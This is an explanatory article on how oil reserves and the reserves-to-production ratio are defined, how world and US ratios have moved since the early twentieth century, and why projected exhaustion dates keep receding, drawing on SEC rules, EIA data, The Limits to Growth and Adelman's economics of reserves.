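# Reserves-to-production ratios, reserve growth and why projected exhaustion dates keep moving back

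## What do reserves, resources and the reserves-to-production ratio measure?

The reserves-to-production ratio (R/P) is a mineral's reserves divided by one year's production, expressed in years. The ratio for oil can be 40 years and still be about 40 years several decades later, although people often read it as the time left before the mineral runs out.

The arithmetic behind the reserves-to-production ratio is sound, and most of the confusion about it comes from the word "reserves". Geologists and petroleum engineers use the word to mean roughly the oil that somebody has already found and could extract at a profit today, while in ordinary speech it suggests everything in the ground. Reserves change when companies drill, prices move or governments rewrite the rules, so they can rise even in a year of record production.

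### From oil in place to reserves

The broadest of these quantities is oil in place, which is all the oil in the rock before any was pumped. Geology fixed that amount, so companies and governments cannot add to it. Estimates of it can be wrong, and they do change.

Much of the oil in a field stays in the small pores of rocks such as sandstone, whatever engineers try. The recovery factor is the share they can bring to the surface, and multiplying it by the oil in place gives the technically recoverable quantity. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), a classification manual sponsored jointly by several of the industry's professional bodies, defines technically recoverable resources as what producers could extract with currently available technology, whether or not extraction would be profitable. Reserves are a smaller quantity, because the manual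 counts only oil that is discovered, recoverable, commercial and still in the ground.

"Resources" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Petroleum engineers use it for all the petroleum in the Earth's crust, including what nobody can recover and what companies have already produced. In the more common sense, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) uses, a resource is material whose form and amount make extraction profitable now or might make it profitable in the future. This includes deposits that geologists suspect exist but have not confirmed. It excludes past production and material too poor to have any prospect of profitable extraction.

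The McKelvey diagram, a box with two axes, is the standard picture of how resources relate to reserves. Vincent McKelvey, director of the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), proposed the scheme in *American Scientist* in 1972, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Classification of Mineral Reserves and Resources*. The USGS and the U.S. Bureau of Mines presented a fuller version in *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals* (1980).

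One axis is geological certainty. "Measured" deposits are the most certain, because geologists have worked out their size and quality from closely spaced drill holes and samples. "Indicated" deposits have samples farther apart, and for "inferred" deposits geologists assume that a known body continues past the last good evidence. Undiscovered deposits are the least certain. Geologists postulate them either because a producing district probably holds more deposits of the same kind or because rocks elsewhere look promising.

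The other axis is economic feasibility. It ranges from material that would be profitable to extract at today's costs and prices, through marginal material that would become profitable after some change in economics or technology, to material that would lose money. Reserves are material known with enough certainty to be classed as measured or indicated, and profitable to extract today.

Drilling, sampling and a few years of observing how a field flows usually move material toward greater certainty on the geological axis, although a dry well can show that an inferred extension never existed. Changes in prices, running costs, taxes and pipelines can move material in either direction on the economic axis by changing what is profitable to extract. The U.S. Geological Survey called the geological description "a relatively unchanging foundation" and considered the economic boundary more variable.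 It also asked estimators to state what their units refer to, which matters for a mineral such as phosphate because the tonnage of ore mined is much larger than the tonnage of concentrate sold.

### Proved reserves and the odds behind them

The definition of proved reserves is legally binding on companies that file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), gives the current wording. It defines proved reserves as the oil and gas that geological and engineering data show, with reasonable certainty, to be economically producible from known reservoirs "under existing economic conditions, operating methods, and government regulations".

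The SEC requires a company to estimate its reserves using the average of the prices on the first day of each of the past twelve months, unless a contract fixes the price. The company may not assume that future conditions will raise prices. *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* (SEC, 2009) introduced the averaging. The SEC's 1978 definition, reproduced in Harrell and Cronquist's *Estimation of Primary Reserves of Crude Oil, Natural Gas, and Condensate*, used prices on the date of the estimate, so a price slump on the last day of the accounting year could shrink a company's reserves.

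A company may count the extra oil from a technique such as fluid injection only when a successful pilot, a working installation in the same or a similar reservoir, or other reliable evidence has made the result reasonably certain. Everyone whose approval the project needs, including governments, must also have approved it. The company must have, or reasonably expect to get, the legal right to produce and all necessary permits. It may count oil it would pump after its contract expires only if renewal is reasonably certain.

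The petroleum engineers' system overlaps heavily with the SEC's but differs on prices. SEC figures depend on the previous year's prices, while evaluators using the engineers' system normally work with the company's own forecast of prices and costs over the life of the project, which can mean the next decade or two.

The Society of Petroleum Engineers also requires a company to show that it firmly intends to develop the field, with a workable plan, likely funding, a market for the oil, and approvals either in hand or on the way. The usual benchmark is to start development within five years. Discovered oil that fails one of these tests is classed as contingent resources. If commercial factors change and the project runs a significant risk of not proceeding, the company must move its reserves back into that class.

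Both systems grade reserves by probability. Let Q be the quantity that a project will actually yield from the date of the estimate onwards. Then:

- 1P, or proved reserves, is a figure for which the probability that Q ≥ 1P is at least 90%.
- 2P, or proved plus probable reserves, is a figure for which the probability that Q ≥ 2P is at least 50%. Actual recovery is about as likely to exceed it as to fall short.
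- 3P adds possible reserves, and the probability that Q ≥ 3P is at least 10%.

The figures are cumulative, so 3P includes 2P, and 2P includes 1P. If a field has a 1P of 130 million barrels, a 2P of 200 million and a 3P of 290 million, its probable reserves are 70 million barrels (2P minus 1P) and its possible reserves are 90 million (3P minus 2P). The 1P figure means there is at least a 90% chance that the quantity recovered will be 130 million barrels or more.

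These percentages strictly apply only when the evaluator has worked out a full range of outcomes. Many estimates instead use a single value for each input, in which case "reasonable certainty" just means a high degree of confidence. Harrell and Cronquist wrote that the industry's 1997 definitions left ambiguities unresolved, including how well that phrase matches the 90% test. They also treated proved, probable and possible as approximate equivalents of the geologists' measured, indicated and inferred. But in 1980 the USGS had remarked that people interchanged the two sets of terms loosely, and it left the industry's set out of its own system.

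Proved reserves are cautious by design. Under the SEC's rule, as more data arrive, a reasonably certain estimate of a field's total recovery should be "much more likely to increase or remain constant than to decrease". Some upward revision should therefore be expected even without new technology. Adding up proved reserves across many fields makes the total even more cautious. If the errors in different fields are unrelated, the total would fall short only if a great many fields produced less than estimated.

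### An invented field

A hypothetical field has 1,000 million barrels in place and a recovery factor of 20%, so a company could technically extract 200 million barrels. A sealing fault splits the field into a main block with 800 million barrels in place and an undrilled block with the other 200 million. The company has not started production, and its reserve figures are central (2P) estimates.

At the start, the company has reserves of 160 million barrels, which is 20% of the 800 million in the main block. The smaller block contributes nothing. Under SEC staff guidance, reproduced in Deloitte's *Oil and Gas Rules*, companies should assign no reserves of any category to a separate fault block like this one until a well has penetrated it. The company then drills that well and finds the oil. It adds 40 million barrels, which is 20% of the 200 million in the smaller block, and its total reserves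 rise to 200 million.

Next, suppose the price of oil falls. A well costs money to run even when it yields little, so as output declines, sales eventually stop covering the running costs. A lower price makes this happen sooner. If only 15% of the oil in place would now be profitable to extract, reserves drop to 150 million barrels, and the other 50 million remain technically recoverable. How quickly reported reserves fall depends on the reporting rules. The SEC's twelve-month average would reflect the lower price gradually, whereas a company using the industry's system could keep reporting all 200 million barrels if it had reasonable grounds to forecast that the price would recover.

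The company now successfully pilots a better extraction method, injecting water to push oil towards the wells, and the recovery factor rises to 35%. At the lower price, only 25% of the oil in place is worth producing, so reserves reach 250 million barrels once the full project has its approvals. Even if the technique has been familiar elsewhere for decades, it adds to this field's reserves only when there is good evidence that it works in rock like this.

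Finally, the government bans drilling in the smaller block. That removes 50 million barrels (25% of 200 million) from reserves, which fall back to 200 million. Under U.S. Geological Survey guidelines, however, legally restricted material stays in its category, with a note giving the quantity and the reason. The field would still have reserves of 250 million barrels, 50 million of them restricted.

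| Event | Oil in place (million barrels) | Technically recoverable (million barrels) | Reserves (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main block drilled | 1,000 | 200 | 160 |
| New well in the smaller block | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Price fall | 1,000 | 200 | 150 |
| Better extraction method | 1,000 | 350 | 250 |
| Drilling ban in the smaller block | 1,000 | 350 | 200 |

### Dividing reserves by production

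The formula for the ratio is:

R/P = reserves at the end of a year ÷ production during that year

Suppose the invented field starts producing after the ban and yields 8 million barrels in its first year. Reserves at the end of that year are 192 million barrels, so the ratio is 192 ÷ 8, or 24 years. Published ratios normally use proved reserves, so an official figure for this field would be lower.

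The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2025*, an annual compilation of energy data by country, uses the same formula. The Institute describes the result as the time that the remaining reserves would last if production continued at the previous year's rate, an assumption that matters a great deal. The national figures are also less certain than the decimals in such tables suggest. The Institute draws on official sources and third-party data, warns that the figures may not meet standards such as the SEC's, and did not update its reserves tables for the 2025 edition.

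Even with perfect data, the ratio would leave out future additions to reserves. The 24-year figure excludes the 150 million barrels in the invented field that the company could technically extract but that are currently unprofitable or off limits, and it excludes oil in fields that nobody has found. A company also has little reason to spend money today on proving oil that it would not sell for 30 years. Visualizing Energy's *Is the reserve-to-production ratio for fossil fuels a meaningful indicator?*, an explainer from a university-based research group, similarly attributes the low and fairly steady American ratio to companies no longer paying for capacity that would take decades to earn back its cost. If that is right, a low ratio can reflect ordinary commercial prudence and is weak evidence that oil is about to run out.

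The ratio also holds production constant. If the company doubled its output, the same reserves would last half as long. If equipment failures halved its output for a year, the ratio would roughly double, even though the company had no new reserves. Energy Education's *Reserves/production ratio* argues that published ratios probably overstate how long reserves will last, since consumption tends to rise. It adds that climate change could instead reduce consumption, in which case some of the reserves might never be extracted.

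Then there is the limit on how fast a field can flow. The ratio describes 24 years of steady output followed by an abrupt stop, and oil fields do not behave like that. Pressure in the rock drives oil towards the wells, and as a field ages the pressure usually falls and more water comes up with the oil, so yearly output declines. Suppose output in the invented field falls by 4% a year after the first year. Ignoring the point at which the company would give up on the last trickle, all future output adds up to exactly the reserves:

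8 × (0.96 + 0.96² + 0.96³ + …) = 8 × 0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 192 million barrels

After 24 more years, the field would have produced about 120 million of those barrels. It would have 72 million left and be producing about 3 million a year, so its ratio would still be 24 years. But its annual output would have fallen by more than 60%, and anyone who relied on its oil would have felt the shortage long before then.

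## How has oil's ratio moved since the early twentieth century?

The world ratio was about 30 years in 1980, reached roughly 40 in the late 1980s and was above 50 by the 2010s, contrary to the common claim that the world has always had 40 years of oil left. The American ratio has stayed much lower, mostly between 9 and 12 years since the 1950s, even though US output first fell by half and then more than doubled.

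### The world ratio

The best-known series of world ratios comes from the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, which BP published until 2022 and the Energy Institute took over in 2023. In that series, the ratio rose from 29.7 years in 1980 to 53.4 years in 2020, the highest value in the period (Nabetani, 2024, *Overview for the industrial trend of exploration and development*). Perkins (2016), writing for S&P Global, reported a BP figure of 50.7 years for the end of 2015.

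Estimates for earlier years are less reliable. The usual figures are about 20 years in 1948 and 35 years in the early 1970s. If the later figure is right and comparable with the series that follows, the ratio must have fallen during the 1970s before it began to climb.

The ratio rose because reserves grew faster than output. An analysis in Energy Bulletin, using data from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that world reserves grew by 136% between 1987 and 2017. Nabetani attributes the growth to Canadian oil sands and American shale oil, which companies could count as reserves under the SEC's rules from January 2010.

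American shale explains little of the rise in the world's ratio. According to BP's figures, as given by Perkins, US reserves rose by 78% after 2009, to 55 billion barrels in 2015. That increase of about 24 billion barrels added less than one year to the world ratio, since the world was producing about 33.5 billion barrels a year. The ratio had risen by 21 years since 1980. Oil sands, Venezuela's heavy oil and the upward revisions that OPEC governments made in the 1980s each added much more. The SEC's rules do not govern what those governments report.

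The pandemic also raised the 2020 ratio by cutting oil output that year. A 7% fall in output is enough to raise a ratio of 50 years to almost 54. Reserves had been roughly flat since 2011, as Perkins pointed out, even though oil sold for more than $100 a barrel for part of that time. High prices should increase reserves by making more oil profitable to extract. Spencer Dale, BP's chief economist, put more weight on the long upward trend than on annual changes. The trend since 1980 was upward, but most of the rise came before 2011, so it's weak evidence that reserves would keep growing.

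### The American ratio

The US figures come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics office. For 1955 to 1975, the ratios below are year-end reserves from EIA's *Crude Oil, Natural Gas, and Natural Gas Liquids Proved Reserves* divided by annual output, based on EIA's *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2011*. In 1970, for example, the country produced 9.637 million barrels a day, or 3.52 billion over the year. It ended the year with 39.0 billion barrels of reserves, so the ratio was 39.0 ÷ 3.52, or 11.1 years.

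The later rows use two EIA tables that list both reserves and output. *Total U.S. proved reserves of crude oil and lease condensate* covers 2007 to 2017, and a newer table runs to 2024. Both include lease condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas near the well.

| Place | Year | Reserves (billion barrels) | Output (billion barrels) | R/P (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
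| World | 1980 | – | – | 29.7 | Nabetani |
| World | 2015 | 1,698 | – | 50.7 | Perkins |
| World | 2020 | – | – | 53.4 | Nabetani |
| US | 1955 | 30.0 | 2.48 | 12.1 | EIA (reserves), EIA (output) |
| US | 1960 | 31.6 | 2.57 | 12.3 | EIA (reserves), EIA (output) |
| US | 1965 | 31.4 | 2.85 | 11.0 | EIA (reserves), EIA (output) |
| US | 1970 | 39.0 | 3.52 | 11.1 | EIA (reserves), EIA (output) |
| US | 1975 | 32.7 | 3.06 | 10.7 | EIA (reserves), EIA (output) |
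| US | 2008 | 20.6 | 1.85 | 11.1 | *Total U.S. proved reserves of crude oil and lease condensate* |
| US | 2012 | 33.4 | 2.39 | 14.0 | *Total U.S. proved reserves of crude oil and lease condensate* |
| US | 2020 | 38.2 | 4.15 | 9.2 | EIA |
| US | 2024 | 46.0 | 4.81 | 9.6 | EIA |

The US ratio has mostly stayed between nine and 12 years since at least the late 1940s, the range given by Reuters analyst John Kemp. It dipped to about 8.5 years in 1986, when Alaskan oil was flowing at close to its highest rate, and reached 14 in 2011 and 2012, when companies were adding shale oil to their reserves faster than they could pump it.

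The US ratio was 11.1 years in both 1970 and 2008, because annual output fell by 48% and reserves fell by 47%. US wells produced roughly 100 billion barrels between 1971 and 2008, about two and a half times the 1970 reserves, and 20.6 billion barrels of reserves remained. Companies must therefore have added more than 80 billion barrels to reserves over that period. If they had added none and output had stayed at its 1970 level, the reserves would have run out in about 1982.

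After 2008 output reversed its decline. By 2024 output was 2.6 times as high as in 2008 and reserves were 2.2 times as high, so the ratio had fallen by only a year and a half. Because the ratio was about 10 years during both a long decline in output and a boom, it can't be used on its own to predict either one.

The 1970 and 2008 ratios are not as closely comparable as they look, because their reserve estimates come from different sources. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, produced the estimates until the late 1970s, when EIA started its own. In the three years both series cover, 1977 to 1979, EIA's estimates are 8% to 13% higher, which adds about a year to the ratio. Condensate has a smaller effect. Excluding it from the 2008 reserves, but not from output, would lower that year's ratio to 10.4.

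The choice of 1970 also affects the comparison. Reserves jumped that year largely because the industry added Prudhoe Bay, a giant field in northern Alaska that had no pipeline to market. Alaska supplied only 229,000 of the country's 9.6 million barrels a day. The 11-year ratio therefore included oil that nobody could yet deliver, and the ratio for the fields supplying the country was lower.

### Before 1950

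The US oil ratio probably started the twentieth century above 40 years and dropped below 20 by 1920. That would reconcile two accounts that seem to conflict. Visualizing Energy puts the ratio above 40 years in the early twentieth century, followed by a steady decline to about 10 in the 1960s, while another account gives a range of 8 to 17 years since 1920.

According to EIA figures, the United States had 25.3 billion barrels of reserves at the end of 1950 and was producing about 2 billion a year, which gives a ratio of just under 13. The ratio was still above 12 in 1960. Nearly all of the fall from 40 must therefore have happened in the first half of the century, rather than steadily into the 1960s.

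The reason the ratio fell is less clear. Visualizing Energy attributes the high early ratio to a chaotic industry, in which each huge discovery set off a rush to build more production capacity than the market could sustain. But more capacity should lower the ratio, because it lets companies empty a field faster. Zapp's *Future Petroleum Producing Capacity of the United States* (1962), a U.S. Geological Survey bulletin, describes how companies before about 1930 drilled closely spaced wells in new fields and pumped them without restriction. The early ratio may have been high because companies for a while found oil faster than they could drill the wells to produce it, or the earliest reserve estimates may have been too rough to give a meaningful ratio.

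From about 1930, engineers learned that producing oil more slowly at first preserves natural pressure in the rock and recovers more oil overall. Many states banned wasteful production, and some also limited output to what they expected the market to buy. Zapp explained that these practices raised reserves relative to the rate at which wells could produce.

The steady American ratio of the 1950s was due in large part to state regulators, who limited production. American wells could have produced about 9.9 million barrels a day at the beginning of 1957, but actual output was about 6.8 million in 1955 and 7.0 million in 1960. If every well had run at its efficient maximum, the same reserves would have given a ratio of between eight and nine years instead of about 12.

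### Official warnings

Government bodies have warned of an oil shortage for as long as these ratios have existed. The best-known American examples come mostly from second-hand accounts, which usually omit any conditions attached to the originals. According to these accounts, the US Bureau of Mines estimated in 1914 that the country had about ten years of oil left, and the US Geological Survey estimated about nine in 1919. The Interior Department reportedly estimated 13 years in both 1939 and 1951.

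The 1951 warning looks like an ordinary R/P ratio that somebody turned into a date, since the US ratio was just under 13 years at the end of 1950. That ratio was a fair description of the industry's working stock, but as a forecast it meant the oil would be gone by 1964. At the end of 1965 the country had 31.4 billion barrels of reserves, more than when the warning was made. Proved reserves had already reached a record in 1950, according to an industry announcement carried in *American Oil Reserves*, a newspaper report from New York in March 1951.

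The warnings of 1914 and 1919 came when the industry was still small. According to USGS's *Our Mineral Supplies*, the United States had produced about 4 billion barrels by 1916, after well over half a century of drilling. Both warnings implied that the oil would be gone by 1929, but the country produced more than 1 billion barrels that year, according to a later review of oil estimates in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

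In a televised address in April 1977, President Jimmy Carter said that if world oil consumption could keep rising by 5% a year, as it had in the past, the world could use up all its proven reserves by the end of the 1980s. People who quote him as predicting that oil would run out by 1990 leave out the condition. Consumption did not keep rising at that rate.

Even with the condition met, Carter's date appears to be too early. Suppose reserves equal 29.7 times the current year's output, which was the world ratio in 1980, and output then grows by 5% a year. The reserves are gone after n years, where:

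1.05 + 1.05² + … + 1.05ⁿ = 29.7

This gives n of about 18 years, so counting from 1977, the reserves would have lasted until about 1995. For them to run out by the end of 1989, the starting ratio would have had to be about 19 years, far below the actual one. Unlike the plain ratio, Carter's reasoning allowed for growing output, but it still assumed no additions to reserves for more than a decade.

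Optimists also made mistakes. In 1962, Zapp observed that estimates of America's total recoverable oil made before 1950 had already proved unreliable. He concluded that a lack of undiscovered oil would not limit producing capacity for the next 10 to 20 years "at least". US output peaked eight years later. But Zapp had said capacity would keep growing on the condition that demand justified another expansion in drilling like the one after the Second World War. Exploration declined during the 1960s, so the peak doesn't strictly refute him.

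According to Resources, American forecasts grew increasingly optimistic until 1973, the year of the Arab oil embargo. Two years later, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated the country's original stock of crude oil and natural gas liquids at 249 billion barrels, with only 113 billion still to be discovered. The public was used to hearing figures above 400 billion. These were estimates of resources, so they could change by hundreds of billions of barrels while proved reserves barely changed.

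The ratio showed no sign of the 1970 peak in output. It was 11.0 years in 1965, 11.1 in 1970 and 10.7 in 1975, when output was 13% below the peak. Resources explained that the industry used proved reserves to gauge what its existing wells could produce, and called it "particularly misleading" to equate those reserves with years of supply.

### Why today's figures disagree

There is no single up-to-date world ratio. The Energy Institute's 2024 edition gave reserves only up to 2020, as Nabetani noted, and the Institute did not update those tables in 2025. A more recent ratio needs reserves figures from another source, and the main alternatives measure different things. OPEC publishes what its member governments report. Rystad Energy, a Norwegian consultancy, makes its own field-by-field estimates, and its figure for proved reserves is much lower.

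The trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal surveys official reserve figures country by country. Its *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas gas reserves* uses the Brazilian regulator's figure of 16.84 billion barrels at the end of 2024, up from 15.89 billion a year earlier. The final evaluation for Alberta, home of Canada's oil sands, was not ready, so the magazine estimated the province's reserves from preliminary data and the provincial regulator's guidance. A world total built this way mixes figures of different ages and quality.

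It also mixes different liquids. The magazine's previous survey, *OGJ survey shows global oil reserves increase while natural gas reserves decline*, gives Mexico 5.9 billion barrels of oil. About 9% of that is natural gas liquids, such as propane, which EIA lists separately from crude oil for the United States. The same difference probably explains much of the gap between two figures for US reserves in 2015. BP reported 55 billion barrels and a ratio of 12 years, while EIA reported 35.2 billion barrels of crude and condensate, which gives 10.3 years. BP's reserves were more than 50% higher, but its ratio was less than two years higher because its output figure also covered more liquids. Combining one provider's reserves with another's output is a larger danger, because liquids counted in one figure may be missing from the other.

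The dispute that could change the world ratio by far the most is over whether governments report their reserves accurately. Dale told reporters that OPEC countries held more than 70% of the world's reserves and the five largest private oil companies less than 3%, so audited company accounts cover only a small part of the total. Perkins reported that Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist of Shell, thought world proved reserves could be overstated by up to half. If he meant that half of BP's 1,698 billion barrels should not be counted, the 2015 ratio would drop from 51 years to 25. If he meant that the reported total was one and a half times the true one, the ratio would drop to 34. Both results use the upper end of one critic's range.

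## Why can the ratio stay level while the exhaustion date moves back?

The exhaustion date implied by a reserves-to-production (R/P) ratio is the current year plus the ratio. If the ratio is 40 years in 1980 and still 40 years in 2020, the date moves from 2020 to 2060. A level ratio therefore moves the date back by one year every year, and a rising ratio moves it back faster. In the BP series, the world oil ratio rose from 29.7 years in 1980 to 53.4 years in 2020, so the implied exhaustion date moved from about 2010 to 2073, a shift of almost 64 years in 40 years.

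The ratio can stay level only if companies keep adding oil to reserves. They usually add it about a decade before they need it, because proving oil costs money and oil that will sell in the distant future is worth very little today.

### How much must companies add?

Let T be the ratio, P this year's production and g the growth in production since last year. Last year's production was P/(1 + g), so reserves at the start of this year were T × P/(1 + g). To keep the ratio level, reserves must be T × P at the end of the year. Companies therefore have to replace everything they pumped and also add the difference between those two stocks:

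additions = P + TP − TP/(1 + g) = P × (1 + Tg/(1 + g))

If production is constant (g = 0), additions only have to match production to keep the ratio level. With a ratio of 40 years and production growing by 2% a year, additions must be 1.78 times production, because each extra barrel of annual production requires another 40 barrels of reserves.

When production is falling, much smaller additions to reserves will keep the ratio level. If the ratio is 10 years and output falls by 3% a year, additions need to be only 0.69 times production. After 20 years, reserves and output are both 46% lower but the ratio is still 10 years, so a level ratio does not rule out depletion. In the invented field, the ratio stayed at 24 years while output fell by 4% a year, and the formula correctly gives additions of zero. US output fell by an average of 1.7% a year between 1970 and 2008, for which the formula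 gives additions of 81% of production, close to what companies added.

The world as a whole has added far more to its reserves than it has produced. The MIT economist M. A. Adelman (1994), in *Sustainable Growth and Valuation of Mineral Reserves*, put world reserves at 51 billion barrels in 1944. By the end of 1993, the world had used 690 billion barrels, and reported reserves had reached 999 billion.

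| Period | Production (billion barrels) | Additions to reserves (billion barrels) | Additions ÷ production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–60 | 77 | 318 | 4.1 |
| 1961–70 | 119 | 439 | 3.7 |
| 1971–80 | 205 | 242 | 1.2 |
| 1981–93 | 289 | 640 | 2.2 |

The low figure for the 1970s supports the earlier inference that the world ratio fell in that decade, when reserves grew by only 6% and output was far higher than in the 1960s. The recovery after 1980 is harder to interpret because OPEC countries reported 434 billion of the 640 billion barrels, and Adelman warned that few countries outside the United States reveal how they estimate their reserves. Outside OPEC, additions were only 1.1 times production.

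### What if consumption keeps growing?

Suppose instead that nobody adds any reserves and consumption grows at a constant rate g. Consumption after t years is P × e^(gt), where e is the base of natural logarithms, and total consumption over n years is P × (e^(gn) − 1)/g. The reserves run out when that total equals TP. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 + gT)/g

This is the continuous version of the sum used earlier to check President Carter's date, and it also gives about 18 years.

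The formula is best known from the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and three co-authors published in 1972. The Club was a private group of scientists, officials and business people, and the book used a computer model to study how long growth in population and industry could continue. For oil, *The Limits to Growth* took known reserves of 455 billion barrels from a 1970 US Bureau of Mines handbook and divided them by annual consumption to get a "static index" of 31 years, which is the R/P ratio. The handbook also supplied the growth rate of 3.9% a year, midway between a high projection of 4.9% and a low one of 2.9%.

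With known reserves: ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) ÷ 0.039 = 20 years

With five times those reserves: ln(1 + 0.039 × 155) ÷ 0.039 = 50 years

Both results match the figures in the book. Multiplying reserves by five adds only 30 years because consumption growing at 3.9% a year doubles about every 18 years. For the same reason, a poor estimate of reserves has a limited effect on the result. The series Adelman used gives reserves of 611 billion barrels at the end of 1970, a third more than the Bureau of Mines figure. Using that number would have raised the static index from 31 years to 42, but the lifetime under growing consumption only from 20 to 25.

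*The Limits to Growth* called the static index "rather misleading" and did not present these figures as a forecast of when oil would run out. It said that actual availability would also depend on many other factors, including ore grades, mining technology and the use of substitutes, which its fuller model covered. For a mineral with a static index of 400 years, such as chromium, the model gave 125 years of use, by which time the last 5% of the original supply was too expensive to extract. Doubling the reserves extended this to only 145 years. The book concluded that, if demand kept growing, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly a hundred years later, in about 2070, so it is too early to test that claim.

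Critics have often attributed a much cruder prediction to *The Limits to Growth*. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article claiming the Club of Rome had written that only 550 billion barrels of oil remained and would run out by 1990. The book's table lists 455 billion barrels and gives no date. But the book's wording did encourage the misreading. It described the lifetime under growing consumption as "probable" if growth continued, and said copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the growth rate of the time.

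Twenty years was a very good estimate of how long the world would take to use 455 billion barrels. By Adelman's figures, the world passed that total in about 1992, some 21 years after the end of 1970. By then, reported reserves had roughly doubled.

The latest official figures are larger still. BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026), a news report on OPEC's annual bulletin, gives world reserves of 1,573 billion barrels at the end of 2025. Rigzone's *OPEC Report Shows Oil Demand Reached Over 105MMBpd in 2025* reports crude output of 74.85 million barrels a day, or 27.3 billion over the year, from the same bulletin. The copper figures for 2025 come from *Copper*, a USGS data sheet (Flanagan, 2026).

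| | Oil | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves in *The Limits to Growth* | 455 billion barrels | 308 million tons |
| Static index | 31 years | 36 years |
| Assumed growth in consumption | 3.9% a year | 4.6% a year |
| Lifetime with growth | 20 years | 21 years |
| Lifetime with growth and five times the reserves | 50 years | 48 years |
| Reserves at the end of 2025 | 1,573 billion barrels | 980 million tonnes |
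| R/P in 2025 | 58 years | 43 years |

Copper reserves have more than tripled, although the original 308 million tons would have run out by 2006 even if mine output had never grown. Much more copper lies outside the reserves. Flanagan cites an assessment for 2015 that put unextracted copper at 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

Consumption also grew much more slowly than the book assumed. At the assumed rates, oil use would have grown to about eight times its original level in 55 years, and copper use to about 12 times. World oil output is now less than twice the consumption behind the 1972 figures, and copper output is 2.7 times as high. Oil's growth since then has averaged close to 1% a year. At 1%, five times the original oil reserves would have lasted 94 years, instead of 50 at the assumed rate.

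The size of the increase in oil reserves depends on whose figures are used. Rystad Energy, which uses a much stricter count, estimates proved reserves at only 14 years of production, according to SweetCrude Reports. Copper has the same problem on a smaller scale. Flanagan lists 100 million tonnes of reserves for Australia, of which 27 million meet the mining industry's reporting code.

### Reserves as an inventory

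All these formulas start from a given quantity of reserves. Adelman objected that companies create reserves by investing in wells. In *Mineral Depletion, with Special Reference to Petroleum* (1990), he wrote that there is no fixed stock, "only a flow into current inventory". A grocer with three weeks of flour on the shelves does not expect to run out in three weeks, because more is on order. Oil companies likewise draw down a working stock and pay to renew it.

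Adelman and Watkins (2003), in *Oil and Natural Gas Reserve Prices 1982-2002*, define a reserve as the total output that engineers expect from capacity already in place. A well that starts at 1,000 barrels a day and declines by 10% a year yields 82 barrels a day after 25 years. If any lower rate would not cover its running costs, its reserves are its output over those 25 years, about 3.35 million barrels. The company can record them as soon as the well is ready to produce. Since the well starts at a rate of 365,000 barrels a year, this working stock gives it a ratio of about nine years.

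If a well's output declined 10% a year and the well could run forever, its ratio would be exactly 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10 years. In general, when output from existing wells declines at a steady rate, R/P is roughly one divided by that rate. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, Adelman found that output in 1993 was 10.3% of reserves, and the official reserves report gave an underlying decline rate of 9%. Companies also record reserves for some wells they firmly plan to drill, so the match is never exact. But a national ratio of about 10 years mostly reflects how quickly existing wells run down, and is a poor guide to how much oil companies might develop later.

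Reserves can be used up and replaced many times, and not only in the United States. Adelman and Lynch (1997), in *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism*, describe the same pattern for all countries outside OPEC. Together, these countries had reserves of 29 billion barrels in 1944, extracted 433 billion by the end of 1995 and had 231 billion left. Much of the replacement came from fields that companies had already discovered.

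### Why companies don't prove oil decades ahead

A company pays to prove a barrel now but earns money from it only when it sells it. A dollar received later is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could be earning a return. At a discount rate of 10% a year, which Adelman called conventional, a dollar received in 10 years is worth 39 cents now (1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰), and one received in 40 years is worth 2 cents.

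In Adelman's American figures for 1992, developing a barrel cost $2.87, and selling it brought in $10.68 after running costs, royalties and taxes. If that amount stayed the same, a barrel sold in 10 years would have a present value of $4.12, more than it cost to develop. A barrel sold in 40 years would have a present value of 24 cents, so the company would lose over 90% of its investment. The company could wait just under 14 years to sell a barrel before it would lose money.

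In practice a company can't choose a date for each barrel, because a field yields a declining flow. Adelman, De Silva and Koehn (1990), in *User Cost in Oil Production*, allowed for this. Let a be the share of reserves that a field produces each year, which is one divided by its ratio, and let i be the discount rate. If prices stay constant, adding up all the future income and discounting it gives:

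value of a barrel in the ground = net price × a/(a + i)

At a discount rate of 10%, a barrel in the ground is worth half its net price if the field has a ratio of 10 years, and so produces 10% of its reserves a year. If the ratio is 40 years, the field produces 2.5% of its reserves a year and a barrel is worth only a fifth of its net price.

Sales of oil properties are roughly consistent with this. The industry's old rule of thumb was that a barrel in the ground sells for half its net price. In 1992 the average sale price was $4.71 a barrel, or 44% of the net price in Adelman's table. Engineering studies from the 1950s also found that reserves sold for more per barrel when the field was producing quickly.

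A company with a decade of reserves has little reason to pay to prove more until it has used some of them. As it proves new reserves to replace the oil it produces, its exhaustion date moves back. This explains how the ratio can stay steady without lucky discoveries, but it also means the company hasn't tested whether there is affordable oil for later decades.

### Why some countries have reserves for centuries

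Some countries have a lot of distant supply, which is odd if it is worth so little. MUFG's *The World's Largest Oil Reserve-to-Production Ratio (R/P)* (2026) puts Venezuela's ratio at more than 800 years by some estimates. The country has an estimated 300 billion barrels in reserves and produces less than 1 million a day.

Many state producers have cheap oil, which should lower the ratio in a competitive market. Faster production brings income forward, but it costs more because it needs more wells per barrel of reserves. Cheaper wells therefore make it profitable to drain a field faster. In the model of Adelman and colleagues, if the most profitable plan at a 10% discount rate is to produce 10% of reserves a year, cutting costs to a tenth would raise the most profitable production rate to about 28% and reduce the ratio from 10 years to less than four.

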